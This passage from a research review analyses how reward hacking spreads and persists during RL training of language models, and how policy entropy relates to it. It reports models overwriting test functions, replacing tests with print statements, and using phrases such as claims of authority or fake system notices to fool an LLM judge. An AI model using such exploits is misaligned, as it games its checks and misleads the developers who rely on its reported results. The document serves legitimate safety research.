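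In a second experiment, the starting model gave the same wrong answer about equally often on every problem. Training then suppressed that answer whenever it was rejected on some problems, even if it was accepted on half of them. An agent that attempts an exploit everywhere is penalized wherever it fails, but it can avoid most of those penalties by attempting the exploit only where it tends to work. A model that can judge from the prompt or the files whether an exploit will succeed may therefore adopt it faster, even if it attempts it no more often overall.

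These results also affect which verifier mistakes are worth fixing. Li and colleagues used a model with two kinds of error, one wrong answer accepted on all 64 problems and another specific to each problem. They compared fixing the shared error with fixing all 64 specific ones. Each repair removed the same number of accepted mistakes. At the lower learning rate, fixing the shared error led to 98.7% accuracy and fixing the specific ones led to 90.9%. At the higher rate, the difference was 38 points. Training reward stayed above 97% either way, so it didn't show which repair had worked.

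A KL penalty moved training back towards the idealised mix, but this did not always help. When each problem had its own wrong answer, a strong penalty held the rate of hacking at its starting level instead of letting training suppress it, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%.

The experiment was much simpler than a production run, with answers only two digits long. The researchers also taught the model the wrong answers beforehand, so the experiment tests how an exploit spreads rather than how a policy discovers one. Li and colleagues suggest that the same effect could explain why studies of language models disagree. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles, editing the test file worked on every problem, and hacking grew. In Zhang's 2026 comparison of leaky and repaired test suites, each faulty program worked on only one task, and reinforcement learning did not increase the share of faulty programs.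 The explanation remains a hypothesis because nobody has measured how the models in those studies distributed their attempts.

In a related study, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic prompts that each included a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The suggestions were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, models whose suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a test.

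A policy can copy suggestions across prompts without doing any arithmetic. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is twice as likely to be correct as a random guess. The verifier penalised every wrong answer and never rewarded agreement itself, but copying still spread because copied answers earned reward often enough.

### Varied training can favour general strategies

The multiplication problems all belong to one environment, but production training mixes many. A strategy that works in most environments is rewarded in each of those, while a trick specific to one environment can spread only through rewards from that environment's rollouts.

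Suppose a training step has 10,000 rollouts, split equally among environments. One exploit works in every environment and another works in only one, and each appears in 0.1% of the rollouts where it works. With ten environments, the general exploit appears about ten times per step and the specific one about once. With 100 environments, the general exploit still appears about ten times per step, but the specific one appears about once every ten steps. Adding environments without adding rollouts therefore doesn't change how often the general exploit appears, but it makes competing behaviors that work in only one environment rarer, including honest skills.

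*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, models how a policy can be taken over by reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on its conclusions. The essay assumes that each rollout uses either reward-seeking or a skill specific to its environment. It also assumes that both approaches improve at a rate that depends on how many rollouts use them, and that progress in one environment partly transfers to similar ones.

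If reward-seeking earns more on average and transfers at least as well as the specific skills, it takes over once there are enough different environments, even if it starts out rare. The lower its starting probability, the more environments are needed. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations in which environments differed in difficulty and similarity gave the same qualitative result.

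Variety may not favour reward-seeking if specific skills improve quickly, or if learning about the grader in one environment helps little in the next. The essay also assumes that getting better at a task in one way does not help with the other way, an assumption it calls probably unrealistic. It proposes measuring transfer and learning speed in small language models before relying on the prediction. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for why traits spread during training. It also predicts that more varied training at fixed compute favours strategies that work across environments.

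Reward-seeking is not the same as reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could hardcode its answers to unit tests. If it refrains because it expects a grader to catch it, it is seeking reward but not hacking. A simple game-playing agent, by contrast, can exploit a scoring flaw without any concept of reward. The models of varied training therefore predict more hacking only where hacking earns reward in many environments. Varied training could favor a general exploit, such as rewriting a test report, without the model reasoning about reward at all. A reward-seeking model trained with effective checks might behave well as long as it expects those checks.

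Evidence on reward-seeking in language models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning can increase it. They taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that the grader rewarded one thing while users or developers wanted another, and later versions followed the grader more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this by comparing published Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR, but did not find the effect. Neither study varied the number of environments, so neither directly tests the prediction about variety.

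Jin and colleagues found that entropy stayed higher when they trained on more prompts. A larger, more varied set of prompts could therefore slow entropy collapse while making it easier for a general exploit to beat narrower ones.

### The update signal peaks halfway and then disappears

Soubki and colleagues describe how any behaviour spreads with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average trait in a population. For a behaviour that one can recognise from the response alone, the equation reduces to

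change in the behaviour's average level = Cov(ω, s)

where s measures how strongly a response shows the behaviour, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies that response's probability. If s is simply 1 for a hack and 0 for anything else, and h is the share of rollouts that hack, this becomes

change in h = h · (1 − h) · (average ω for hacks − average ω for other rollouts)

Suppose an update multiplies the probability of hacks by 1.05 on average and that of other rollouts by 0.95. If half the rollouts hack, the hacking rate rises by 2.5 percentage points. If only 1% hack, the same gap between the factors raises the rate by about 0.1 points, and the increase is equally small at 99%. A takeover therefore tends to start slowly, speed up and then slow again, following an S-shaped curve.

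Prime Intellect observed this pattern with the word "silver". At first the word was rare, so the hidden reward hardly varied within groups and training had little to reinforce. Then the word's rate rose from near zero to about 50% in roughly 20 steps. In every run where the word took over, the variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the point where the rate rose above 50% and stayed there. At the peak, between 34% and 58% of responses contained the word. The variance then fell back to zero as nearly all responses included it.

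A variance peak near the takeover is largely to be expected, because the variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1 is h · (1 − h), which is highest when h is 50%. The peak is not a separate cause of hacking, and it comes too late to be an early warning. Rising variance in a reward component can still alert developers during a takeover if they can score that component separately. In ordinary coding environments, honest passes and hacks both count as 1, so developers cannot tell from the variance of the total reward which is spreading.

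Once all eight rollouts in a group earn the same reward by hacking, every advantage is zero, so the group no longer pushes the policy towards the exploit or away from it. The policy can then keep hacking because it gets no signal to change.

### Entropy rises and then falls

Consider only the choice between honest work and hacking, ignoring how each rollout carries it out. Measured in bits, the entropy of that choice is

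H(h) = −h · log₂ h − (1 − h) · log₂(1 − h)

An even choice has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, equal to 0.69 in natural-log units. During a takeover, the entropy rises until hacking reaches 50% and then returns along the same path:

| Rollouts that hack | Entropy of the choice (bits) | Variance of a hack indicator | Groups of eight with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.010 | 7.7% |
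| 10% | 0.469 | 0.090 | 57% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.250 | 99.2% |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.090 | 57% |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.010 | 7.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.8% |

A policy that hacks once in 1,000 rollouts and one that works honestly once in 1,000 both have an entropy of 0.011 bits. Low entropy shows that a policy has settled on one behaviour, but not which one. If the verifier accepts both behaviours, the reward will also be high and nearly constant for both policies.

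The table also suggests that an exploit can take over a policy with little variety left. At 0.1% hacking, the choice of whether to hack already looks almost fully collapsed, yet a batch of 256 rollouts still contains a hack about once every four steps. If those hacks earn enough reward, the exploit's spread raises entropy at first, then lowers it as hacking becomes the usual choice. High entropy in the middle of a takeover is therefore partly a result of the exploit's success, and low entropy at the end does not show that an earlier loss of variety caused the hacking.

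The rise in entropy can be brief. If the odds of hacking grew by a steady 7% per step, close to the average in Wong and colleagues' earlier environment, hacking would take about 100 steps to go from 0.1% to 50% and another 100 to reach 99.9%. The entropy of the choice between hacking and not hacking would exceed half a bit for only about 60 of those steps.

Even then, the usual chart of policy entropy might not show it, because an even split at one token in a 1,000-token response adds only 0.0007 natural-log units to the average entropy per token. Any larger change would have to come from other differences, such as hacked programs being shorter or more alike than legitimate ones. Researchers would need to classify the rollouts before they could follow a takeover through entropy, and they would then learn more from the hacking rate.

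## Once an exploit dominates, can training still leave it?

If every rollout in a group hacks and earns the same reward, the group does not change the policy. But few policies hack every time, and rollouts that do something else can still change the policy, depending on how their reward compares with the exploit's. Honest work may earn no more than the exploit, another exploit may earn more, or developers may have repaired the verifier so that the old exploit earns nothing.

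### While honest work pays no more than the exploit

If a policy hacks in half its rollouts and works honestly in the other half, its choice between the two has maximum entropy. But if the verifier accepts every rollout, every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and training does not favour honest work.

In practice honest work sometimes fails, and training then favours the exploit. Take the rewards from the three-action example, 1 for the exploit and an average of 0.8 for honest work, and let h be the share of rollouts that hack. The mean reward is 0.8 + 0.2h. The exploit earns 0.2(1 − h) more than the mean, and honest work earns 0.2h less. Under the same update rule, each unit step shifts the balance by

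change in ln(honest share / exploit share) = −0.4 · h · (1 − h)

This is negative for every mix of honest and hacking rollouts. It is −0.1 at an even split, where entropy peaks, and only −0.004 when 99% of rollouts hack. Restoring entropy to such a policy would put more honest rollouts into each batch, but training would also reduce their probability faster. The policy keeps hacking because of the reward, and would do so even if entropy had never collapsed.

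If the exploit and the intended behaviour earn the same average reward and some rollouts fail, training favours whichever is more common, which is the exploit once it dominates.

In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, a hack earned the same reward as an honest solution but also worked on puzzles the model couldn't solve. True reward fell in two of the seeded models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, as they learned to hack, so they were no longer producing honest solutions they had previously found. The two models that hacked without seeding began to do so as their true reward levelled off.

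A KL penalty pulls a policy back towards its starting point, even when all the advantages are zero. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, show why this may not be enough. They group rollouts whose probabilities rise and fall together during training into "strategies", and prove that under a fixed KL penalty, the highest-reward strategy, which can be an exploit, can take any share short of 100% if its lead in reward is large enough relative to the penalty's strength, β. In the ideal policy under a KL penalty, a lead of 0.2 multiplies the starting ratio of exploits to honest solutions by e^(0.2/β), which is about 7 when β is 0.1 and about 485 million when β is 0.01.

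### When another exploit pays more

A policy can leave one exploit for another that the verifier accepts more often. Lyu and colleagues saw this in some of the six runs where they had seeded only two phrases that fool an LLM judge:

| First to take hold | Acceptance rate | Step | Other phrase | Acceptance rate | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 61% | 60 | Claim of proof | 90% | Never |
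| Claim of authority | 61% | 50 | Claim of proof | 90% | 70 |
| Opening brace | 69% | 40 | "Thought process:" | 86% | 50 |
| Opening brace | 69% | 40 | "Thought process:" | 86% | 170 |
| Claim of proof | 90% | 60 | Fake system notice | 30% | Never |
| Claim of proof | 90% | 50 | Fake system notice | 30% | Never |

In the first four runs, the phrase that took hold first was the one the judge accepted less often. It spread first because the policy initially used it more. In three of those runs, the phrase with the higher acceptance rate then took hold as well and had replaced the first by step 300. In the last two runs, the phrase that spread first already had the higher acceptance rate, so, as one would expect, the other phrase did not replace it. Three other runs in the study also had a later exploit, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first.

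These changes happen because a takeover raises the average reward that a phrase has to beat. In the runs with the two claims, the judge accepted about 21% of responses at the start. Once the claim of authority fills most groups, the average approaches 61%. Treating all prompts as alike gives these rough average advantages:

| Response | Acceptance rate | At the start | After the claim of authority takes over |
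|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempt | 21% | 0 | −0.82 |
| Claim of authority | 61% | +0.98 | 0 |
| Claim of proof | 90% | +1.69 | +0.59 |

The claim of proof still has a positive advantage after the takeover, so training can make it more common if the policy samples it. Ordinary attempts now score well below average, so a return to honest work is even less likely than before.

In the first run in the table of phrases, the policy had stopped producing the claim of proof, so training could not reinforce it and the claim of authority stayed dominant. This is the clearest sign in these experiments of lock-in through lost exploration. Starting rates do not explain the outcome, since the claim of proof made up 0.59% of responses at the start of this run and only 0.39% at the start of the run where it later took over. Chance early in training may have made the difference.

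This is still only one run, and it ended at step 300. A phrase can be absent from a few thousand rollouts and still have a small probability. If the two claims were the only behaviours left, exact updates would raise the claim of proof from 1% of rollouts to 50% in about 190 unit steps. Starting from 0.1%, this would take about 1,750 steps, and from 0.01%, about 17,000. This kind of lock-in is therefore a matter of degree, but a short run can end before a rare behaviour becomes common, as it would if the lock-in were permanent.

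More exploration would not have stopped this policy from exploiting the judge, because the behaviour it had lost was a more reliable exploit.

### After developers repair the verifier

Fixing the flaw behind an exploit makes honest solutions score higher than the exploit, but the policy still has to produce some to learn from them. If all eight rollouts in a group use the exploit after it stops working, they all score zero and the group provides no learning signal. Like the exploit before it was learned, honest success is now a rewarded behaviour that the policy may rarely sample.

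The more often a policy hacks, the fewer honest successes it produces. If a fifth of honest attempts succeed and each step has 256 rollouts, a policy that hacks 40% of the time produces about 31 honest successes per step, while one that hacks 99.9% of the time produces about one every 20 steps. The same repair could work almost immediately for the first policy and take a long time for the second.

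Scoring detected hacks below ordinary failures would help. In a group of seven hacks and one honest attempt, the honest attempt would then have an advantage of about +2.5 even if it failed. Training could move towards honest attempts before any of them succeeded, although it would also reward careless ones.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, changed the verifier after hacking had taken hold. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on programming problems, with incomplete tests that allowed much the same three exploits as Golechha and colleagues' environment. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on these tests but less than 10% on the complete ones. Hacking reached 25% of rollouts, their threshold for onset, around step 164. At about step 180, when hacking had reached 40%, they continued training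 copies of the model under several different rewards.

Three of the copies had two of the exploits blocked and the third left open. Sixty steps later, the policy had moved to whichever exploit still earned reward, which accounted for between 49% and 61% of rollouts and between 85% and 91% of all hacks.

Another copy trained on the complete tests, which none of the exploits worked on. Its hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% in 20 steps and later to 3%, while the share of programs that passed both sets of tests rose towards 49%. The pass rate on the complete tests had peaked at the same level before hacking took over. Training can therefore leave an exploit quickly once the exploit no longer earns reward.

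But the exploit was not entrenched in this policy, which hacked 40% of the time. At that rate, about 98% of groups of eight would contain both hacks and other rollouts, so training could compare the two under the new reward. The experiment does not show what would happen to a policy that hacks nearly every time.

The change was also easy to undo. After 80 steps on the complete tests, Beigi and colleagues brought back the flawed ones, and hacking rose from 3% to 25% in 22 steps. The original model had needed 164 steps to reach 25%. Part of the difference is that the policy was still hacking occasionally when the flawed tests returned. It also seems to have learned faster, since the odds of hacking grew by about 11% per step when hacking returned, compared with roughly 4% per step just after it first emerged.

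This may be because the model still understood the exploits. Beigi and colleagues showed it a fixed set of hacked programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it and why. The model understood all three points well for about 73% of the programs, a figure that hardly changed during the 80 steps of honest training. Repairing the verifier stopped the hacking but left this knowledge in place. If a later environment had a loophole, the model could start hacking again long before an untrained model would have found the loophole.

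### When the exploit still pays something

Developers can also reduce the reward for an exploit without eliminating that reward. Khalifa and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after seeding it with hacking examples. An honest solution earned 1, a failure earned 0, and a hack earned 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the run. Applying the penalty would need only a program that checked whether the model had edited the files. Hacking stayed below 20% at all three levels, compared with 80% to 90% without a penalty, and the true reward kept improving. Larger penalties worked better and also reduced hacking on HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark, from 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests to 15%.

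These penalties were in place from the start of reinforcement learning, when the model hacked close to 0% of the time. The results show that a penalty can keep an exploit from taking over, which is easier than removing one that already dominates.

GRPO's arithmetic suggests that the same penalties would be much weaker after a takeover. If one rollout hacks while the other seven fail, the hack's advantage is +2.47 whether it earns 1 or 0.25, because GRPO rescales the rewards. The penalty matters only when the group contains an honest success to compare with the hack. With one honest success, one hack and six failures, the advantages are:

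| Reward for the hack | Advantage of the honest success | Advantage of the hack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | +1.90 | +1.29 |
| 0.25 | +2.40 | +0.27 |

Even here, training strengthens the hack, though less than the honest solution. A hack that always earns a reward of 0.75 has a higher average reward than honest attempts that succeed less than 75% of the time. Khalifa and colleagues' model may have mostly avoided the hack because it learned to solve the puzzles before hacking could spread. In a run without hacking examples, the true reward reached about 0.78, just above the hack's 0.75.

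Suppressing an exploit does not guarantee that the model will do the task honestly instead. Khalifa and colleagues also tried two wordings of an instruction not to tamper with the tests. Hacking fell faster than it did with penalties, but the true reward dropped to zero under the stricter wording and settled near 40% under the milder one.

### Is settling on honest work permanent?

A policy that has settled on honest work can also leave it. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, although the prompt never suggested it. A correct program and a successful overwrite earned the same reward. Training went through three phases:

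- For about the first ten steps, many rollouts replaced the test function but failed. The new version still contained real checks, and the model's own program could not pass them.
- From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After about step 25, they returned to replacing the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail. Successful hacks soon dominated.

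The pattern appeared in both models with all five random seeds. Wu and Tang suggest that honest attempts taught the models what a passing output looks like, which led them to the better hack. Alternatively, the print version may have been present at a low rate from early on and needed 25 steps to spread. In that case, the honest phase was just the period after the failed hack declined and before the working one spread.

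Wu and Tang also tested whether a shortage of honest reward caused the return to hacking. On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never went back to hacking during the run. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, did go back. They then limited the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update to 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 out of 256. Lower limits brought hacking back sooner in both models.

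The experiment with limits is the stronger evidence because it changes how much training reinforces honest work while keeping the problems the same. In that experiment, honest work persisted in Phi-4-mini only while training kept reinforcing it. The three-action example shows the same pattern.

The honest phase on the harder problems lasted only about 15 steps, so the policy had hardly settled. A policy that has solved nearly every problem honestly for thousands of steps might be much harder to shift, since a hack has no advantage in a group where all the honest attempts pass. Phi-4-mini's run on easier problems suggests this, but it lasted at most a few hundred steps. Wu and Tang used a KL penalty with a β of 0.001, but Phi-4-mini still returned to hacking and ended up doing it 99.9% of the time on the test problems.

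### Are abandoned behaviours erased or just never started?

How developers might bring back a behaviour depends on why it disappeared. A model that has lost the ability has to learn the behaviour again, while for one that still has the ability but never starts, a small intervention at the right point might be enough.

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) separated these possibilities using number puzzles like those of Khalifa and colleagues, but without an exploit. A program listed every valid solution to each puzzle and grouped the solutions by their first number and operation. For the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, for example, one group begins by multiplying 4 by something. Between training steps 50 and 275, the share of valid solutions that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%.

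Zhou and Li then wrote the first number and operation for the model and let it continue. At step 275, it completed a valid solution from the chosen group 21% of the time, compared with 1.8% when it generated its own opening. Picking a continuation at random would succeed about 7% of the time. Twenty-eight openings had led to solutions at step 50 but never did in 320 attempts at step 275. When given one of these openings, the step-275 model finished correctly 53% of the time, about as often as the step-50 model (48%).

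The drop in probability was therefore mostly in the first few words. Training made each opening token about 90 times less likely on average, but each later token only about 1.3 times less likely. This is consistent with how policy gradient works, because training on the routes the policy still takes improves the arithmetic that all the routes share.

Sampling more randomly did little to reopen these routes. On 100 test puzzles, with 64 attempts at each, the late model found 11.1% of valid solutions:

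| Change to the late model | Share of valid solutions found | Accuracy of a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 27.8% |
| Asking for a different method | 12.5% | 28.2% |
| Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 12.7% | 26.4% |
| Blending some layers with the step-50 model | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| Taking half the attempts from the step-50 model | 21.1% | 16.1% |

An earlier checkpoint helped much more than a higher temperature. This suggests that when a policy is stuck on an exploit, returning to a checkpoint from before the exploit dominated may recover legitimate solutions better than adding randomness to the current policy. The comparison covers only ways of sampling from a trained model, so it does not show what more randomness during training would have preserved.

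These puzzles need only six to ten more tokens after the opening. Longer problems create more chances for error, although Zhou and Li found that models given an abandoned first calculation still reached the right answer 85% of the time on school mathematics and 71% of the time on harder problems.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) examined the 2% to 3% of mathematics problems on which reasoning models had become stuck after RLVR.

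On these problems, between 51% and 88% of a model's responses gave the same wrong answer, compared with 32% on other hard problems. For nine of the most persistent cases, the researchers supplied the start of a correct solution written by the original model. Supplying the first 128 tokens produced no right answers in 288 attempts. Supplying 4,096 tokens produced right answers in 17% of attempts, and five of the nine problems remained unsolved. A short correct opening is not enough when the model returns to its preferred answer later in the response. These were the hardest cases the researchers could find, so they show that deep lock-in exists but not that it is common.

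Huang and colleagues describe a broader loss. In their runs with Qwen and Phi models, accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly, and they conclude from prompting tests that distinct reasoning strategies had become increasingly inaccessible. This need not contradict Zhou and Li, who also found that asking for a different method recovers little. A model may be unable to switch strategies when asked but still able to finish a solution that someone else has started with a different strategy.

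Huang and colleagues kept several strategies in use during training by giving the model prompts that suggested four different methods for each problem and adding a term that stopped any one method from growing much faster than the rest. Qwen3-4B reached 56.7% on a set of competition problems, compared with 43.3% under ordinary GRPO. The prompts alone brought no improvement on these problems. The added term balances whichever responses are counted as successful, so with a flawed verifier it could preserve an exploit alongside the legitimate methods.

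All of this work concerns honest ways of solving problems. The evidence on policies that hack is less direct, but it also suggests that much of the honest skill survives. After Phi-4-mini had learned to hack, Wu and Tang tested it without access to the test function. It solved only 1.2% of problems like those it had trained on, compared with 15.2% for a model that had never had access. On HumanEval it still solved 57%, compared with 68%. The model kept most of its coding ability but hardly used it on the kind of problem where it had learned to hack.

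Khalifa and colleagues found a similar dependence on the prompt. In some runs, they told the model during training that it could override the tests, and it did so in nearly every rollout. When they removed that sentence from the prompt after training, hacking almost disappeared in both models they tested. A policy can therefore seem unable to stop using an exploit on its training prompts, yet behave differently when the prompt changes slightly. Changing the prompt might give developers honest rollouts for a repaired verifier to reward.

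## Does changing a policy's entropy change how much it hacks?

Entropy and hacking often change in the same training run, but this does not show that one causes the other. When an exploit takes over, it raises entropy and then lowers it. Getting better at the task also lowers entropy and makes many exploits less useful. To test whether entropy itself affects hacking, researchers would have to set entropy deliberately and keep everything else the same. No published study appears to have done this.

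### An experiment that could settle it

Every run would start from the same checkpoint, with one exploit at a known base rate, say 0.1%, and use the same prompts, verifier, temperature and number of rollouts per step. Only entropy during training would differ. Lyu and colleagues' seeding method could set the base rate. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers that researchers could use to hold entropy near a target by continually adjusting the training update.

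The experiment would measure three outcomes:

- **Discovery:** the step at which the policy first earns a reward with the exploit.
- **Onset:** the step at which the exploit passes, say, 50% of rollouts.
- **Persistence:** how many steps the policy takes to abandon the exploit after the researchers repair the verifier.

The persistence runs should all start from the same checkpoint, one that already hacks. Otherwise, some policies would be hacking more than others at the time of the repair and would take longer to recover for that reason alone. Another set of runs could count how often policies use the exploit without rewarding it, to show how entropy affects the exploit's probability before any reinforcement.

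| Hypothesis | Discovery | Onset after discovery | Persistence after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse prevents discovery | More entropy means more runs find the exploit | No prediction | No prediction |
| Collapse entrenches exploits | No prediction | More entropy slows the takeover | More entropy speeds recovery |
| Entropy only reflects other changes | No difference | No difference | No difference |

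Entropy collapse could both keep a policy from finding exploits and entrench any it finds. If so, keeping entropy high would lead more runs to hack, but each would spend less time hacking. A study that reported only the final hacking rate would mix the two effects and might find no difference.

Repairing the verifier matters because a policy with more entropy still favours an exploit with a higher reward, but also makes more honest attempts, which it can learn from after the repair. Suppose training adds an entropy bonus, α times the policy's entropy, to the rewards in the three-action example. In the long run, hacks outnumber honest attempts by e^(0.2/α) to one. With 256 rollouts per step, the policy makes about 30 honest attempts per step when α is 0.1, but only one every 86 steps when α is 0.02.

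A well-funded laboratory could afford the experiment. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU-hours for their 325 runs, or 28 per run. At that rate, running 20 seeds for each combination of five entropy levels and three base rates would take about 8,300 GPU-hours. Twenty seeds would be enough to detect a large effect, but not a moderate one. If the exploit emerged in 50% of runs at one entropy level and 30% at another, researchers would need about 93 runs at each level for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

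Deng and colleagues' runs are the largest published set that comes close to this design, but the researchers did not set entropy.

### Each way of changing entropy changes something else

Trainers have several ways to raise entropy, and each can affect hacking by another route.

**Asymmetric clipping**, which raises only the upper bound, lets unlikely tokens grow faster, including those that begin an exploit. A token that starts at 0.1% and grows by the maximum in every batch needs about 34 batches to reach 50% under the usual bound of 1.2, but only 25 under a bound of 1.28. Hacking could start earlier because each reward has more effect, even if the policy explores no more widely.

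**An entropy bonus** rewards uncertainty of any kind. In the three-action example, with honest work at 95% and the exploit at 0.1%, about 99% of the probability that the bonus takes from honest work goes to failures and only 1% to the exploit. The extra failures lower the average reward, which increases the exploit's advantage. If hacking rose, the cause could therefore be worse performance rather than better exploration.

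**A KL penalty** preserves only as much variety as the starting model had. It also keeps rare exploits from disappearing and common ones from spreading, so it can increase or reduce hacking. In Li and colleagues' multiplication task, a strong penalty preserved wrong answers. But *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) describes more hacking under a weak penalty, as GRPO drifted towards short answers that earned reward with little or no reasoning.

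**Sampling temperature** changes how often the policy produces the exploit in the first place. Suppose the exploit depends on one choice between two tokens, and the model gives the exploiting token a probability of 0.1%. With 256 rollouts per step:

| Temperature | Chance of the exploit per rollout | Expected exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.005% | One every 75 steps |
| 1.0 | 0.1% | One every 4 steps |
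| 1.2 | 0.32% | Four every 5 steps |

These temperatures are hard to compare because their base rates differ by a factor of about 60. Higher temperatures also make mistakes more likely throughout the response, such as the nonsensical tokens and hallucinations that *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) warns of.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compared training temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 in a setting with reward hacking. All three runs collapsed to short responses, and in a separate test a KL penalty did not prevent collapse. But the reward in these runs was based on the model's token entropy, so hacking the reward meant changing entropy. The comparison therefore cannot show how entropy affects other exploits, such as overwriting a test file.

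The number format can also affect entropy. Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding log-probabilities to a common 16-bit format makes the ratios used for clipping too high on average. Rewarded tokens then reach the upper clipping bound too early, which lowers entropy. Two runs with the same nominal settings could therefore differ in entropy because they use different software.

To separate entropy's effect from these side effects, researchers could produce the same entropy curve with different methods, such as clipping in one set of runs and an entropy bonus in another. If hacking followed the curve under every method, entropy would be the likely cause. If hacking differed between methods at the same entropy, the side effects would matter more.

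The runs should also match in how varied their behaviour is, which entropy measures imperfectly. *RC-GRPO* (2026) trained a tool-using model, and its best run improved as entropy fell from 0.079 to 0.037. The method gives the model a target reward level, so rollouts in a group can differ even when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token at each step.

None of these methods can distinguish an exploit from an honest solution that the verifier also accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by swapping the labels, so that every accepted hack counts as correct and every accepted correct answer counts as a hack. The training record would stay the same because the verifier's rewards would not change. An update that reduced hacks under one set of labels would reduce correct answers under the other, so no method that relies only on the policy and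 the verifier can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers.

This rules out a guaranteed effect of entropy on hacking, but there could still be a useful tendency. For example, if exploits are usually rarer than honest solutions, changing entropy could affect the two differently.

### A fixed bonus does not produce a fixed entropy

Setting entropy to a chosen level is difficult. *Magistral* (2025), a report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, describes two tests on a 3-billion-parameter model. With the same entropy bonus, entropy fell when the training data contained only mathematics and rose out of control when the data also included code.

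A higher upper clipping bound worked better on both datasets, maintaining entropy on mathematics and letting it decline on the mixed data. For the main model, Mistral adjusted the bound by hand between 1.26 and 1.28 to keep entropy stable. Mistral also dropped the KL penalty, which had mainly hindered training.

An entropy bonus is constant in strength, but the pressure from rewards depends on the data and changes as the policy learns. An experimenter who gave half the runs a bonus could therefore end up with lower entropy than intended on one dataset and incoherent text on another.

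Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, had the same problem with a search agent built on a 4-billion-parameter model. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The agent's attempts became so similar that their rewards no longer differed, and learning stalled. Verma then tried a fixed entropy bonus in two further versions. Entropy still collapsed with a small bonus, while a large one made it explode and the agent produced noise. No constant value kept entropy in a useful range, because a bonus that balanced the pressure on entropy at one point in training was too weak or too strong later.

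A higher clipping bound only delayed the collapse. The fifth version kept that bound and added Clip-Cov, which blocks updates on a tiny share of tokens where probability and advantage are both unusually high. Cui and colleagues had found that these tokens caused much of the fall in entropy. Entropy then levelled off near 0.73 and fell slowly to about 0.64 by step 750.

Other groups have seen similar instability with an entropy bonus. In *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), entropy spiked after 1,500 steps. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), which trained on very few examples, reports entropy explosions with incoherent text. A short experiment could miss a spike that late, so researchers would need to check the entropy curve throughout the run as well as the setting they chose.

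Verma's agent also hacked its reward. In one run, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, because the agent could earn reward for search activity without finding the right answer. Verma addressed this by making the reward for good search behaviour depend on correctness. The book shows that entropy problems and hacking can need different fixes. But it does not compare hacking rates between versions with different entropy, so its stable version does not show that controlling entropy prevents hacking.

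### Entropy can change when there is nothing to learn

Random rewards let researchers study entropy without a useful signal from the verifier. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and rewarded each response according to a virtual coin flip. Entropy fell steadily with standard clipping and rose without it, as in Park and colleagues' similar experiment. The reward was equally uninformative in both cases, so the direction of the entropy change was not evidence of the reward's quality.

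Accuracy did not follow entropy in any fixed way either. On a mathematics benchmark, accuracy often improved when training without clipping raised entropy, and sometimes declined when training with clipping lowered it. A Llama-based reasoning model trained without clipping improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. Chen and colleagues concluded that entropy and performance have no deterministic causal relationship.

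Their theory suggests that the same intervention can raise or lower entropy depending on the starting policy. For a choice between two options, unclipped training on random rewards lowers entropy on average if the more likely option has a probability below about 82%, and raises it if the probability is higher. A policy that strongly favors one option, whether honest work or an exploit, may therefore respond differently from one that gives both options similar probabilities.

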